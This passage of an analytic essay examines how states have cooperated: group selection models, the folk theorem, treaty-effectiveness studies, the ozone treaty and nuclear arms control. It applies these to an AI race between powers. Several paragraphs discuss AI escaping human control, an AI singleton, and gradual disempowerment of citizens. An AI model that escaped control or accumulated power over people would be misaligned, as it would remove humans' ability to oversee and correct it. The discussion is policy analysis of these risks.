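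Copying can also weaken the pressure to build institutions. *Source-sink cooperation dynamics constrain institutional evolution in a group-structured society* (2021) models people who imitate cooperative behaviour in other groups. If this happens often enough, groups without effective institutions also do well, and competition stops favouring groups that spend resources on institutions. A country might similarly use safety methods developed under a neighbour's strict regulator without paying for its own.

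### Can bargaining replace competition?

Powers, van Schaik and Lehmann (2021), in *Cooperation in large-scale human societies*, doubt that competition between groups was the main cause of large-scale cooperation. Under their institutional path hypothesis, people remained largely self-interested as societies grew, but kept changing the rules so that cooperation still benefited them. For example, when the Ache of South America took up farming, they argued and voted at local meetings to make common fields private, without a rival group having to defeat them first.

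Lehmann, Powers and van Schaik (2022), in *Four levers of reciprocity across human societies*, extend this reasoning to the planet and explicitly reject the idea that global cooperation would need competition between planets. They rely on the folk theorem from game theory, under which cooperation can be stable in a group of any size if players care enough about the future, know enough about one another's past conduct and cannot tell when the game will end.

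The four-player public goods game described earlier shows how. Suppose everyone contributes until somebody free rides, and then nobody contributes again. The free rider earns 44 once and 20 in every later round, while a contributor earns 32 each time. If players value each round at a fraction δ of the one before, contributing pays as long as

32/(1 − δ) ≥ 44 + 20δ/(1 − δ),

which is true when δ is at least 0.5. With 1,000 players the threshold rises to only 0.62, and no number of players would push it above 0.625.

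Group size alone therefore does little harm to cooperation. But the threat works only if every player notices one free rider, who lowers each player's payoff by just 0.03 units. A single mistake also ends cooperation for good. The theorem shows only that cooperation is possible. A group in which nobody contributes is stable too, so people still have to agree on which arrangement to adopt.

Lehmann and colleagues compared five kinds of society, from mobile foragers to liberal democracies, and concluded that larger ones need more of four features.

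| Feature | How it helps | Does the world have it? |
|---|---|---|
| Nested groups | Members watch one another in small groups, and each group can deal with others as a single player | Yes, in the form of companies, states and alliances |
| Local enforcement | People with first-hand knowledge reward or penalise those they deal with | Yes, since states can withhold trade, aid or technology |
| Central enforcement | Offenders face one authority that controls the use of force | No; the UN Security Council can order sanctions, but each of its five permanent members has a veto |
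| Formal rules | Everyone can look up what conduct to expect | Partly, since states can refuse to join treaties and can leave many of them |

Lehmann and colleagues argue that people cannot contain large social dilemmas without central coercive power, and that a large, specialised society that cooperated efficiently without it would refute their theory. The world economy is extremely specialised and has no central enforcer, so their theory implies that global cooperation should remain patchy. Their hope for cooperation across the whole planet therefore seems premature.

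The builders of AI may be an exception because there are few of them. In the same comparison, foragers and early farmers enforced rules within local groups without an authority over the whole society. A handful of governments resembles a camp more than a nation in this respect, although no camp had a member that could destroy the rest.

Bargaining also favours those with the power to bargain. Powers and colleagues give the example of ancient Egypt, where despots biased the rules in their favour. The deals between governments and AI companies discussed earlier carry the same risk.

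The two theories are partly compatible. Powers and colleagues accept that people may create rules by bargaining and that competition between groups may then help the better rules spread. Jørgensen, Weinberger and Waring (2024), in *Evolution and sustainability*, report that Peter Richerson, who helped develop the theory of cultural group selection, also wants people to steer cultural change toward long-term goals. The ozone treaty suggests that foresight can partly replace selection. Foresight can do this only where people agree on what lies ahead, and they do not agree about AI.

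### When the smaller group comes first

Smaller groups can also destabilize cooperation in the larger group that contains them. Schnell and Muthukrishna (2024), in *Indirect reciprocity undermines indirect reciprocity destabilizing large-scale cooperation*, model players who belong to a local group and to a global group made up of all the local ones. Each player can contribute one unit to a local pot, a global pot or neither. Players then decide whether to help a random member of their local group, based on that person's reputation.

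Suppose there are five equal-sized local groups and each player has one unit to contribute, which becomes 3 in the global pot but only 2 in a local one. If everyone pays into the global pot, each player receives 3. If one group switches to its local pot, its members receive 2 from it and still get 2.4 from the global pot, for a total of 4.4, while everyone else falls to 2.4. The other groups have the same reason to switch, and once they all do, each player receives only 2. Reputation does not prevent this, because the people whose help a player needs have gained from the switch. Global cooperation wins only if a unit in the global pot becomes more than 10, which is the local return multiplied by the number of groups.

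In *The cultural evolution of large-scale human cooperation*, Schnell (2025) discusses this result alongside a more hopeful model in which groups climb a "cooperation ladder" as growing populations allow them to pursue larger goals. He concludes that large-scale cooperation is fragile and depends on specific conditions.

Gross, Méder and colleagues (2024), in *Indirect reciprocity can foster large-scale cooperation*, object that the model lets players help only members of their own local group. In an experiment where participants often met members of other groups, they helped outsiders as readily as insiders, and outsiders gave the most help to those who had contributed to the global pot. In their *Reply to Gross et al* (2024), Schnell and Muthukrishna agree that frequent contact would favour global cooperation, but point out that people usually deal most with their own group.

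Another experiment suggests that a few regular contacts can be enough. In *Think global, act local* (Hauser, Hendriks and colleagues, 2016), groups of about 39 people played a public goods game. After each round, every player also played a prisoner's dilemma with two neighbours. Players cooperated less with neighbours who had given little to the common pot, and low contributors gave more after both neighbours had refused to cooperate with them.

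The small number of groups is encouraging for AI. If the United States and China are the only two blocs that matter, global restraint has to be worth just over twice what each could achieve for itself, compared with five times in the example. The two governments also deal with each other on trade, finance and much else, so each could use those dealings to respond to the other's conduct on AI, although officials still answer first to people at home.

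### Have states united without a common enemy?

Independent states have rarely merged by agreement. In *Uniting States*, Parent (2011) studied five major attempts and concluded that leaders can create a lasting union only when their states face a threat that is strong, has no end in sight and endangers all the members about equally.

| Attempted union | Danger from outside | Other pressures | Outcome |
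|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 1787 | Britain and Spain | Debt, unrest and quarrels over trade | Has lasted, despite a civil war |
| Switzerland, 1848 | Larger monarchies nearby | A short civil war the year before | Has lasted |
| Sweden and Norway, 1814 | Russia | A Swedish invasion of Norway | Shared a king but kept separate governments; parted in 1905 |
| Gran Colombia, 1819 | Spain | Simón Bolívar's army and prestige | Broke up by 1831, after Spain's defeat |
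| European Union, from the 1950s | Soviet Union | Trade, and peace between France and Germany | Common laws but separate armies |

The American case fits Parent's account fairly well. In 1787 British troops still held forts on American soil, Spain had closed the lower Mississippi to American ships, and Congress had no power to tax. But farmers in Massachusetts had also just rebelled over debts and taxes, and many supporters of the new constitution feared that the states would fight one another. Not every state joined freely. Rhode Island held out until 1790, when the Senate voted to cut off trade with it.

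Schwartz (2019), in *Domestic Politics as an Explanation for Voluntary Union*, argues that Parent biased his findings by leaving out valid cases, including the union of Egypt and Syria. Schwartz attributes that union partly to domestic threats and politicians' personal interests. The two countries signed the pact in February 1958, and Syria withdrew in September 1961, according to EBSCO's *Syria and Egypt Form the United Arab Republic*. The case weakens the claim that states unite only when they face an outside threat, but not the claim that a union needs such a threat to last.

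Outside rivals can also break up a loose union. Persuasion's *Out of Many, One Europe* quotes the political analyst Thibault Muzergues, who thinks confederations have never lasted long because centralised governments can do more. A global confederation would have no centralised rival. It might therefore survive with weaker central powers than past unions needed, but it would also lack the fear of outsiders that led their members to join. No historical case can show which effect is stronger. The record still suggests that a treaty on AI is a more realistic goal than a merger of sovereign states.

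### Could AI be the common threat?

Groups can unite against a common threat that isn't a rival group, as villages do against floods. Mikhail Gorbachev later recalled Ronald Reagan asking him in 1985 whether the Soviet Union would help if the United States were attacked from outer space. Gorbachev said it would. AI that escaped human control could also be a common threat to both sides of a rivalry.

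Unlike a flood, AI is something each side builds and may hope to use against the other. Suppose officials in each of two countries believe that speeding up their own AI programme adds 2 percentage points to the chance of a disaster for everyone, but takes 5 points off the chance that their country falls under its rival's power. If they consider the two outcomes equally bad, each government will speed up. When both do so, neither gains on the other and the chance of disaster rises by 4 points. In this example, both governments know about the shared danger, but it doesn't lead them to cooperate.

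Judged by Parent's conditions, the danger from AI could last indefinitely, but governments disagree about how serious it is, and they do not share all of it equally. Losing control of AI would threaten both the country that leads in AI and the one behind it, while a rival's obedient AI mainly threatens the country behind. General alarm about AI could even make the race worse if officials conclude that they must not let the other side get such a powerful technology first. Evidence that whoever builds a system is likely to lose control of it would do more to encourage cooperation.

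Nuclear weapons presented the same mixture. In 1946 the United States proposed an international authority to own or control all dangerous atomic work. The United States wanted controls in place before it gave up its bombs, while the Soviet Union wanted the bombs banned first. The two countries never agreed on such an authority, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

### Forecasts of a world state

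Some scholars expect unification to happen anyway. Robert Carneiro, whose theory of the state the previous section described, estimated in 1978 that the world had several hundred thousand independent political units around 1000 BCE. He extrapolated the decline since then to a single world state by about 2300. Another forecast based on past growth put the date nearer 3500.

The projected date of a single world state depends heavily on the curve used. If 600,000 political units became 200 in 3,000 years, the number halved about every 260 years. At that rate, going from 200 states to one would take roughly another 2,000 years. But the number of states has risen recently. The United Nations had 51 members in 1945 and has 193 today, largely because empires broke up. Carneiro's theory also relies on conquest, which nuclear weapons have made far more dangerous.

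The philosopher Nick Bostrom described a more general possibility in "What Is a Singleton?" (2006). A singleton is a world order with a single decision-making authority at the top, able to prevent threats to its own supremacy and to control the most important features of its territory. It might be a democratic world government, a dictatorship or an AI system. Bostrom suggested that intelligent life from Earth will eventually form one. A singleton could end arms races because it would have no rivals, but it could govern well or badly.

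A state or company with a lasting advantage in AI could impose a singleton without agreement from others, and fear of that makes unity by consent harder to reach.

### What a united world could lose

Immanuel Kant preferred a league of free states to a universal monarchy, which he expected to become a soulless despotism and then collapse into anarchy. The economist Bryan Caplan argued in 2008 that a totalitarian world government could last much longer than past tyrannies, because its subjects would have no other country to compare their lives with or escape to. Soviet subjects could compare their lives with those of people in the West, and some could escape there.

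An honest mistake could become permanent as well. Columbus took his plan to Spain after Portugal turned it down. In China, a single court ended the ocean voyages of the early fifteenth century, and no other court could revive them. If a world authority set the wrong safety standard for AI, no country would be free to demonstrate a better one.

Fabiano and Caleiro, in *What Got Us Here Won’t Get Us There*, argue that an attempt at full global cooperation could fail because smaller groups would keep forming inside the large one, since people find it more efficient to deal with partners they already know. Preventing this would mean banning lasting friendships, families and leaders, which they consider nearly as bad as the disasters that global cooperation is meant to prevent.

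Fabiano and Caleiro also fear that a peaceful society would come to find all aggression repugnant and then fall to the first hostile group it met. Their claim that tolerant groups always lose to hostile ones is too strong, since a group can punish attackers without favouring its own members in everything else. Separate nations also limit how far a failure can spread. If every country relied on the same AI model or safety method, one hidden flaw could affect them all. Fabiano and Caleiro therefore want any united society to keep the ability to divide again.

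In *The Darwinian Trap*, Kristian Rönn warns that history may make cooperation look easier than it is, because people can only look back from a world in which it did not fail completely. He considers both centralised and decentralised solutions. One decentralised solution is to govern supply chains through a "reputational market", a variant of the prediction market, in which people bet on future events. Such a market would not require a world ruler, but it depends on reliable facts, as does the registry proposed earlier.

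A union can also divide power instead of concentrating it. *The Philadelphian system* (2009) treats the American Union between 1787 and 1861 as a middle way between anarchy and rule from above, meant to guard against both war and despotism at home. The states kept their own militias, and the central government had only limited powers. The arrangement lasted until a dispute over slavery led to civil war. An AI authority on this model might control only the largest training runs, while its members kept enough power to resist it if it exceeded its mandate. But the strongest members could also use that power to ignore its decisions.

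## What has worked between states?

States rarely merge, but they have signed more than 250,000 treaties. In *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, Poirier and Hoffman summarise a review they published with colleagues in 2022, the first to combine the statistical evidence on whether treaties achieve their aims. Of the six kinds of treaty in the review, only those on trade and finance reliably had the effects governments intended. Treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime matters and security had no measurable effect on average.

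### How do you measure a treaty?

The team searched 11 databases. According to Hoffman's *Most existing international treaties do not work, study concludes*, published by Democracy Without Borders, it went through 24,096 records to find 224 studies that quantified a treaty's effects. The team then combined the results of the 82 better studies. Because these measured things as different as trade and child labour, it converted every result into a Z-statistic, which is the estimated effect divided by its standard error (a measure of its uncertainty). An estimated 4-point rise in school attendance with a standard error of 2 gives a Z of 2, and so does a 40-point rise with a standard error of 20. The review is therefore better at showing which treaties had a detectable effect than how large the effect was.

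Outside trade and finance, treaties did better if they had enforcement mechanisms, such as financial penalties or expulsion. Complaint procedures, oversight bodies and transparency rules made no detectable difference. The team's published plan, *International law's effects on health and its social determinants*, already listed comparisons by subject and by enforcement, so the team probably did not find this pattern by trying one comparison after another. Treaties also seemed to achieve less when more countries negotiated them, perhaps because negotiators weaken the terms until everyone can accept them. Negotiations can still fail, as United Nations talks on plastics did for a second time in August 2025, according to Utrecht University's *Global environmental treaties are paralysed*.

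The treaties in the 224 studies are unlikely to be typical, because researchers need good data and countries outside the treaty for comparison. Trade produces plenty of data, but a treaty that nearly every country joins at once leaves too few outsiders to compare. Governments also choose which treaties to sign. The review linked the Convention on the Rights of the Child to more child labour, and Poirier and Hoffman suspect that repressive governments sign such treaties for diplomatic credit. If so, some of the apparent harm might have happened without the convention. The finding on enforcement has the same weakness, since governments may accept penalties only in treaties they already intend to keep.

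For arms control, "no measurable effect" means very little. The review covered only treaties among more than two countries, so it left out the agreements between the United States and the Soviet Union that limited the largest arsenals. Statistics also cannot show that a treaty has made nuclear war rarer, because there has been no nuclear war since 1945. Transparency may be necessary for enforcement even if it achieves little alone, because nobody can punish an undetected breach.

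### Why valuable treaties attract few members

No court can force a state to join a treaty or keep it, so treaties have to be self-enforcing. Barrett (1998), in *A Theory of International Cooperation*, worked out how many members such a treaty can keep. In one of his examples, each of five countries can restrain itself at a cost of 4. Its restraint is worth 3 to every country, including itself. The table shows what each country earns if only the treaty's members restrain themselves.

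| Members | Each member earns | Each outsider earns |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | 3 |
| 2 | 2 | 6 |
| 3 | 5 | 9 |
| 4 | 8 | 12 |
| 5 | 11 | |

All five countries would do best if they all joined, but only two will sign. A third would earn 5 by joining and 6 by staying out, so it doesn't sign. The two members stay because if one left, the other would lose 1 by carrying on alone, so it would stop too and both would end up with nothing.

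One remedy, based on the folk theorem described in the previous section, is for all five countries to join and threaten to end the treaty for good if anyone leaves. Barrett objects that governments can renegotiate. If one country left, the other four would still earn 8 each by keeping the treaty, and nothing by ending it. A country thinking of leaving knows that the others would keep the treaty, so the threat would not deter it.

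In this model, the number of members is the smallest whole number greater than c/d, where c is the cost of restraint and d is what one country's restraint is worth to each country. In the example, 4/3 gives two members. If restraint instead costs 9 and is worth 2 to each country, 9/2 gives five members, so all five countries sign. The threat now works, because if one country left, the other four would each lose 1 by continuing their restraint. But each country gains only 1 from full cooperation, or 5 in total, compared with 55 in the first example. Barrett concludes that a treaty among many countries can sustain full cooperation only when the total gains are small.

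Governments can also attract more members to a treaty by asking less of them. Barrett points out in *International Cooperation and the International Commons* that free riding can persist even when every country joins, because each may do too little. Self-enforcing treaties therefore tend to have few members or require little of them.

The model assumes that countries are identical, that nobody can withhold the benefit from outsiders, and that there is no contest to get ahead. Under these assumptions, two countries can always sustain full cooperation, but three may be too many. The result for two countries is mildly encouraging for AI if an agreement needs only the United States and China.

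### A tariff on outsiders

Penalties on outsiders can change this result. In the first example, joining leaves a country 1 worse off, because it gives up 4 and gets back 3 from its own restraint. Suppose each member now charges a tariff that takes 0.4 from every outsider and costs the member nothing. Two members take 0.8 from an outsider, which is less than the 1 it would lose by joining, so it stays out. Three take 1.2, so the fourth country joins, and then the fifth. Once all five are in, a country that left would earn 12 minus 1.6, or 10.4, instead of 11, so they all stay and none pays a tariff. The difficulty is getting the first three to join together.

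Nordhaus (2015), in *Climate Clubs*, modeled such a club for the climate. Each member would keep its price on carbon dioxide emissions above an agreed minimum and charge the same percentage tariff on all imports from outsiders. He divided the world into 15 regions and tested tariffs from 0 to 10%. Without a tariff, no region joined. At a carbon price of $25 a ton, a tariff of about 2% was enough to bring in every region. At $50, a 5% tariff secured more than 90% of the possible gains. At $100, most regions preferred to pay even quite high tariffs rather than join, because cutting emissions becomes much more expensive as the carbon price rises, while the harm from a given tariff stays the same.

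At $25 a ton and with no tariff, joining the club would leave the United States $8.2 billion a year worse off than staying out. With a 4% tariff and the other rich countries already in the club, joining would leave it $44.1 billion better off. Most of the change comes from tariffs that the United States would charge the remaining outsiders, and this income would disappear if they all joined. But staying out alone would still be unattractive, since it would cost the country about $10 billion if everyone else charged even a 2% tariff.

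Tariffs suit a climate club as a penalty for staying outside it because a small tariff can benefit the country that charges it, whereas most sanctions hurt both sides. But Nordhaus assumes that governments would change trade law to allow the tariffs and forbid retaliation. Great powers could retaliate, as they could against other sanctions, so his model shows what a penalty could achieve if outsiders had to accept it. He also warns that a climate club could damage the open trading system.

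### Are kept promises just easy ones?

Most states keep most of their treaties, usually without any threat of punishment. The legal scholars Abram and Antonia Chayes attributed most breaches to vague wording, lack of money or skill, and changed circumstances. They recommended talks, technical help and openness rather than sanctions.

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, replied that states can choose treaties that require little of them. They compare this to school orchestras that make no more mistakes after rehearsing less, because they now play easier music. A school board member who misses the change concludes that rehearsals are useless. Downs and colleagues therefore look at a treaty's depth, meaning how far it makes states depart from what they would have done anyway. In their model of two countries that agree to lower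 tariffs, the threat of two periods of retaliation is enough to sustain a cut of 5%, but even the threat of permanent retaliation cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37%.

Much of the arms control of the 1970s fits this critique. The first agreement to limit strategic weapons, in 1972, froze the number of land-based missile launchers roughly where it stood. The second, in 1979, would have let the number of nuclear weapons rise by 50 to 70%. A 1991 treaty cut warheads by about 40%, but the Soviet Union was collapsing at the time, so it's hard to say how much of the cut the treaty caused.

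The Washington Naval Treaty of the 1920s required more of its members, and they broke it more often. Two American aircraft carriers each weighed nearly 36,000 tons, although the limit was 33,000, and Japan and Italy each built a cruiser about 20% larger than it had announced. The United States missed most of Japan's violations, and domestic politics made it reluctant to respond to those it knew about.

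In trade, deeper promises came with stronger enforcement. Under the old rules, a government could veto a ruling against itself. When governments founded the World Trade Organization in 1995, they made permission to retaliate almost automatic. This may help explain why trade treaties did so well in the 2022 review, though another reason may be that members can deny others access to their markets but cannot deny them a safer climate. Even these rules depend on powerful members. Since 2017 the United States has blocked appointments to the organisation's appeals body, which has had too few judges to hear cases since December 2019. A government that loses can therefore often delay the outcome by appealing.

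The critique is persuasive about the limits of high compliance as evidence, but a modest treaty can still be useful because members can make it stricter later.

### How the ozone treaty worked

Manufacturers once used chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. In 1974 two chemists warned that these gases could destroy the ozone layer, which blocks much of the sun's ultraviolet light, and in 1985 British scientists reported a large hole in it over Antarctica. Two years later, two dozen countries signed the Montreal Protocol, which required them to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the century. Later revisions required rich countries to stop making nearly all CFCs by 1996 and poorer ones by 2010. Every member of the United Nations has joined, and scientists expect the ozone layer over most of the world to recover by about 2040.

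Rich countries had strong reasons to limit CFCs even without a treaty. The American government estimated that, even if no other country acted, limiting them would cost the United States about $21 billion and bring it more than a trillion dollars in benefits, mainly by preventing deaths from skin cancer. Barrett argues that every industrial country would have wanted to ban the chemicals on its own. Downs and colleagues cite research suggesting that the Montreal Protocol mainly formalized cuts that producers were already prepared to make.

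Substitutes for CFCs made the decision easier. DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, had long resisted regulation, but it accepted international limits in 1986 and promised in 1988 to stop making CFCs. It could expect to sell the replacements, and a worldwide ban would protect it from competitors who kept selling the cheaper CFCs.

The harder task was to stop production from moving to countries outside the treaty. Members agreed to ban trade with those countries in CFCs and in products that contained them, such as refrigerators. A country that stayed out therefore lost both a source of the chemicals and a market for its goods. Barrett explains that outsiders could believe the threat because members had their own reasons to block the trade. If factories had moved outside the treaty, members would have lost business without saving the ozone layer.

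China and India stayed out at first, because they expected to need many more refrigerators and had caused little of the damage. In 1990 the rich members agreed to set up a fund to pay the extra costs of switching to substitutes, and both countries soon joined. Barrett thinks these payments also made the trade ban fairer, since it would otherwise have punished poor countries for damage they had hardly caused. But the payments created the new problem of making sure that rich members kept paying.

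The treaty also survived breaches. In the mid-1990s Russia announced that it would miss its deadline. Other members threatened to restrict its trade and helped pay to close its factories, and Russia stopped making CFCs in 2000. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC were rising again, and they later traced much of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese government acted against illegal producers, and emissions fell. The scientists could detect the breach without permission to enter a factory because they could measure the gas in the air.

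The original protocol may well have been shallow. But poorer countries were very unlikely to have given up CFCs so soon without the money and the trade ban, so the later treaty did change its members' behaviour. It succeeded because conditions were unusually favourable and because negotiators designed the treaty to deal with the difficult parts of the problem.

### Who should control the atom?

Nuclear weapons were a much harder problem. Early in 1946, American advisers concluded that inspectors alone could not control atomic energy, because a plant that makes fuel for reactors can also make material for bombs. An inspector would have to guess what its owners intended. The international authority described in the previous section would have run every dangerous plant itself, so any such plant run by a country would have been a violation, whatever its purpose.

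The financier Bernard Baruch presented the American plan for such an authority to the United Nations in June 1946. He had added terms that violators should face swift punishment and that no state should be able to veto it. The Soviet Union proposed to ban the bomb first and destroy existing weapons within three months, and it refused to give up its veto. Under the American plan, the Soviet Union would have opened its territory and stopped its own programme while the United States still had bombs, and Americans would have known how to build more even after giving them up. The Soviet plan would have required the United States to surrender its lead before anyone could check that the Soviet Union was not building a bomb in secret.

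Ten members of the United Nations commission voted for the American plan in December, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The plan went no further because the Soviet Union could block it in the Security Council. Better terms might not have saved it, because Stalin was already determined to have his own bomb.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 aimed for less and has lasted. It lets the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China keep nuclear weapons. All other members promise not to acquire them and to accept inspections. In return, they may receive help with civilian nuclear technology, and the five nuclear states promise to negotiate towards disarmament. Members also gain some assurance that their neighbours will not build a bomb. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined and have nuclear weapons, as does North Korea, which announced its withdrawal in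 2003.

In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 states might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Nine have them today. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty can't account for all of the difference, since many members never wanted a bomb. Others relied on American protection, and the United States put heavy pressure on South Korea and Taiwan to stop their programmes. In 2016 Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to adjust for countries choosing whether to join, and still found that members were less likely to seek nuclear weapons. The treaty probably made some difference, but alliances and the norm against using nuclear weapons may have made more.

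### Caught, missed and unpunished

Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency measure a country's nuclear material, put seals and cameras on it, and check it against the country's records. Inspections work well for material a country has declared but can miss material it hides. In the 1980s, inspectors regularly visited Iraq's main nuclear research centre and failed to discover secret work on uranium in other buildings there. United Nations teams found it only after Iraq lost the 1991 Gulf War. Governments responded in 1997 with stronger rules that let inspectors take samples more widely and visit undeclared sites, but each country decides whether to accept these rules.

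In North Korea, inspectors found the breach, but other states failed to stop it. Samples taken in 1992 showed that the country had separated plutonium more often than it admitted. A war would have put millions of South Koreans in danger, and China opposed harsh sanctions. A 1994 deal froze North Korea's plutonium production in return for fuel oil and the promise of two reactors, but it collapsed in 2002. North Korea tested its first bomb in 2006.

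An opposition group exposed Iran's secret enrichment plant at Natanz in 2002. Years of sanctions, especially on oil and banking, helped bring about a 2015 agreement that limited Iran's uranium enrichment. The United States left the agreement in 2018 and restored its sanctions, although inspectors had reported that Iran was keeping to the limits. Iran then enriched far beyond those limits, and in June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites. An agreement can therefore fail because a party loses its reward despite keeping its promises.

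No stronger power could punish the United States or the Soviet Union for breaking an arms treaty. Their treaties worked, to the extent that they did, because each side could watch the other's missile silos by satellite and resume building if the other cheated. A 1987 treaty also placed inspectors outside missile factories. The world's stock of nuclear warheads has fallen from some 70,000 to about 12,000, but the last treaty limiting the two largest arsenals expired in February 2026.

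### What AI has and lacks

The more successful agreements had four advantages, though none of the nuclear treaties had all of them in full.

| Advantage | Ozone | Spread of nuclear weapons | Advanced AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few key players | Few large producers of CFCs | Few suppliers of nuclear technology | Few developers, in even fewer countries |
| Visible breaches | Gas shows up in the air | Large plants and traces of material, but inspectors missed some | Large data centres are visible, but the work inside them mostly is not |
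| A penalty the punisher can afford | Trade bans protected members' own industries | Often against weak states, rarely against strong ones | Possible against small countries, but the leading powers can retaliate |
| A private benefit from joining | Better health, payments and a market for substitutes | Civilian technology and fewer armed neighbours | Less danger, but perhaps the loss of a lead |

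The small number of players is AI's clearest advantage. Visibility is a more serious concern, as the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 shows. The convention banned a whole class of weapons but provided for no inspections. The Soviet Union signed it, then secretly expanded a programme that employed tens of thousands of people. Much of that work looked like ordinary medical research from outside, and a training run that breaks an agreement may similarly look like one that complies.

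The leading powers have few penalties they could bear to impose on each other, because of how they already treat each other. The United States already restricts chip sales to China, so it has less left to threaten China with. It could offer access to chips as a reward for keeping an agreement, much as the ozone fund rewarded poorer countries. But chips, unlike refrigerators, help a rival catch up, and China would remember how Iran lost its reward.

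The benefit of joining an agreement depends partly on what developers have to give up. DuPont could replace CFCs with another product, but a company that slows down its AI research has no obvious substitute to sell. If safety research produced systems that were as useful and less dangerous, developers would give up less by joining. Until then, a country that is behind may see a freeze on AI development as a way to keep it behind, which is how the Soviet Union saw the Baruch plan.

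## Which conditions of past cooperation does advanced AI change?

The Soviet Union rejected the American plan of 1946 for international control of atomic energy, but in the 1970s it signed arms control treaties with the United States. By then neither country could hope to disarm the other, and both expected to go on dealing with each other for decades. Advanced AI could remove that expectation. It could also end rulers' need for ordinary people, leave institutions little time to learn from failure, and introduce new parties that nobody knows how to punish.

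### A breach that ends the game

The repeated prisoner's dilemma shows how much the expectation of further dealings matters. In each round, a party earns R if both sides keep an agreement, P if both break it, and T if it alone breaks it, where T > R > P. As in the earlier public goods example, δ is the value it puts on each round relative to the one before, and a breach ends cooperation for good. Keeping the agreement pays if

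δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

If T is 5, R is 3 and P is 1, a party keeps the agreement as long as δ is at least 0.5.

This assumes that the other side can always retaliate. Suppose instead that a breach has a probability q of winning a lasting advantage, worth W in every later round. The party then keeps the agreement only if

R ≥ (1 − δ)T + δ[qW + (1 − q)P].

The table gives the highest q at which cooperation survives, with the same payoffs as before. The numbers are an illustration, not an estimate.

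| Value of a lasting advantage per round (W) | Highest q if δ is 0.9 | Highest q if δ is almost 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.44 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.20 | 0.22 |

A party with a δ of 0.9 would easily keep an ordinary agreement, but it would break this one if it saw more than about a one-in-five chance of an advantage worth 10. Greater patience hardly helps, because here the reward for cheating also lies in the future.

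Cheating is less attractive when winning is dangerous. *Against racing to AGI* points out that a decisive advantage requires somebody to stay in control of the leading AI systems, and that very rapid progress makes this less likely. If the winner had an even chance of losing control and ending up with nothing, an advantage worth 10 would be worth 5 on average, and the limit on q would rise from 0.20 to 0.44.

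The size of q depends partly on how AI progresses. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) explains that a small lead widens if growth keeps accelerating, even when all developers follow the same path. Suppose one developer is three months ahead of another. If capability doubles every year, the leader is always about 1.2 times as capable as its rival. But if the first doubling takes a year and each later one takes half as long as the last, the leader is twice as capable after 21 months. *Against racing to AGI* replies that rivals could hold a leader back with cyberattacks, or the threat of them, but concedes that better security might prevent this.

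The race also may not be a prisoner's dilemma. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), which models two states that can each race or pause, cites scholars who see a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers restraint if it expects restraint from the other. T is then lower than R in the formula, so two sides that trusted each other would keep an agreement even if they never met again. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of test scenarios for AI models, treats capability races as prisoner's dilemmas and the adoption of safe practices as a stag hunt, another name for a trust dilemma.

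The size of the risk can determine which game the parties are playing. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, two players who always chose safety could expect 59 points each, while two who always chose speed could expect 68 points each multiplied by their chance of not losing everything. Safety was therefore better for the pair only if the chance of losing everything was above about 13%.

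Parties that expect a long future together may still fail to agree on terms. Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, modelled states that negotiate a deal and then have to keep it. A long future makes the deal easier to enforce, but it also gives each state a reason to hold out for better terms, because those terms will last longer. Tingley (2011), in *The Dark Side of the Future*, found a related problem in an experiment where players divided a resource while their bargaining strength changed. They wasted more when they were more likely to meet again, because a player who was about to become stronger could not credibly promise to leave the division alone. A country that expects to pull ahead in AI would have the same difficulty making a credible promise.

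### Do rulers still need their people?

Rulers who needed soldiers and taxes often had to give their subjects something in return. The clearest modern evidence comes from the world wars. *The Conscription of Wealth* (Scheve and Stasavage, 2010) found that countries taxed the rich much more heavily when they mobilised mass armies. Without war, neither universal suffrage nor left-wing government was associated with large increases in these taxes. *Taxation as Compensation*, Daniel Hemel's review of Scheve and Stasavage's later book, reports that the average top income tax rate rose from 4% in 1913 to 63% in 1920 in rich countries that mobilised for the First World War, and from 10% to 17% in those that did not.

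Scheve and Stasavage think taxes on the rich rose because of an argument about fairness, that a state conscripting young men should conscript wealth as well. In the British Parliament, arguments that higher taxes would make up for some other inequality rose from under 6% of all claims about fair taxation to 62% once the war had begun. Hemel suspects that bargaining power mattered more, because governments needed soldiers and the people who could supply them could demand more in return. Dorr and Shin (2020), in *War, inequality, and taxation*, found that mass war raised taxes on the rich only where elites lacked the economic resources to prevent it, which supports Hemel's view. Neither explanation accounts for the American top rate, which stayed above 90% for about a decade after the Korean War.

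The political scientists John Ferejohn and Frances Rosenbluth apply the bargaining argument to a much longer period. According to NYU Law's summary of their book, *A Fighting Chance for Democracy* (2017), medieval rulers relied on heavy cavalry and could ignore the peasants, but gunpowder armies needed many infantrymen, so elites had to concede some rights. Ferejohn worries that professional armies, robots and remote weapons make ordinary people less important to defence.

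States began to need fewer soldiers well before today's AI. Onorato, Scheve and Stasavage (2012), in *Technology and the Era of the Mass Army*, studied 13 great powers from 1600 to 2000. Armies grew sharply after 1859, when railways first carried and fed large forces in a war, and shrank after about 1970, as missiles became more precise. Top tax rates did fall in many countries, but people kept the vote, which suggests that democracy did not depend only on the need for soldiers. It may have lasted because states still needed people as workers and taxpayers.

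*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI could remove those needs as well. A government that taxed AI companies instead of wages, and used AI in its offices and army, would lose much less by neglecting its citizens. It could also watch them more closely. None of this would require a machine to seize power, because each ministry and company would replace people where AI did the job better.

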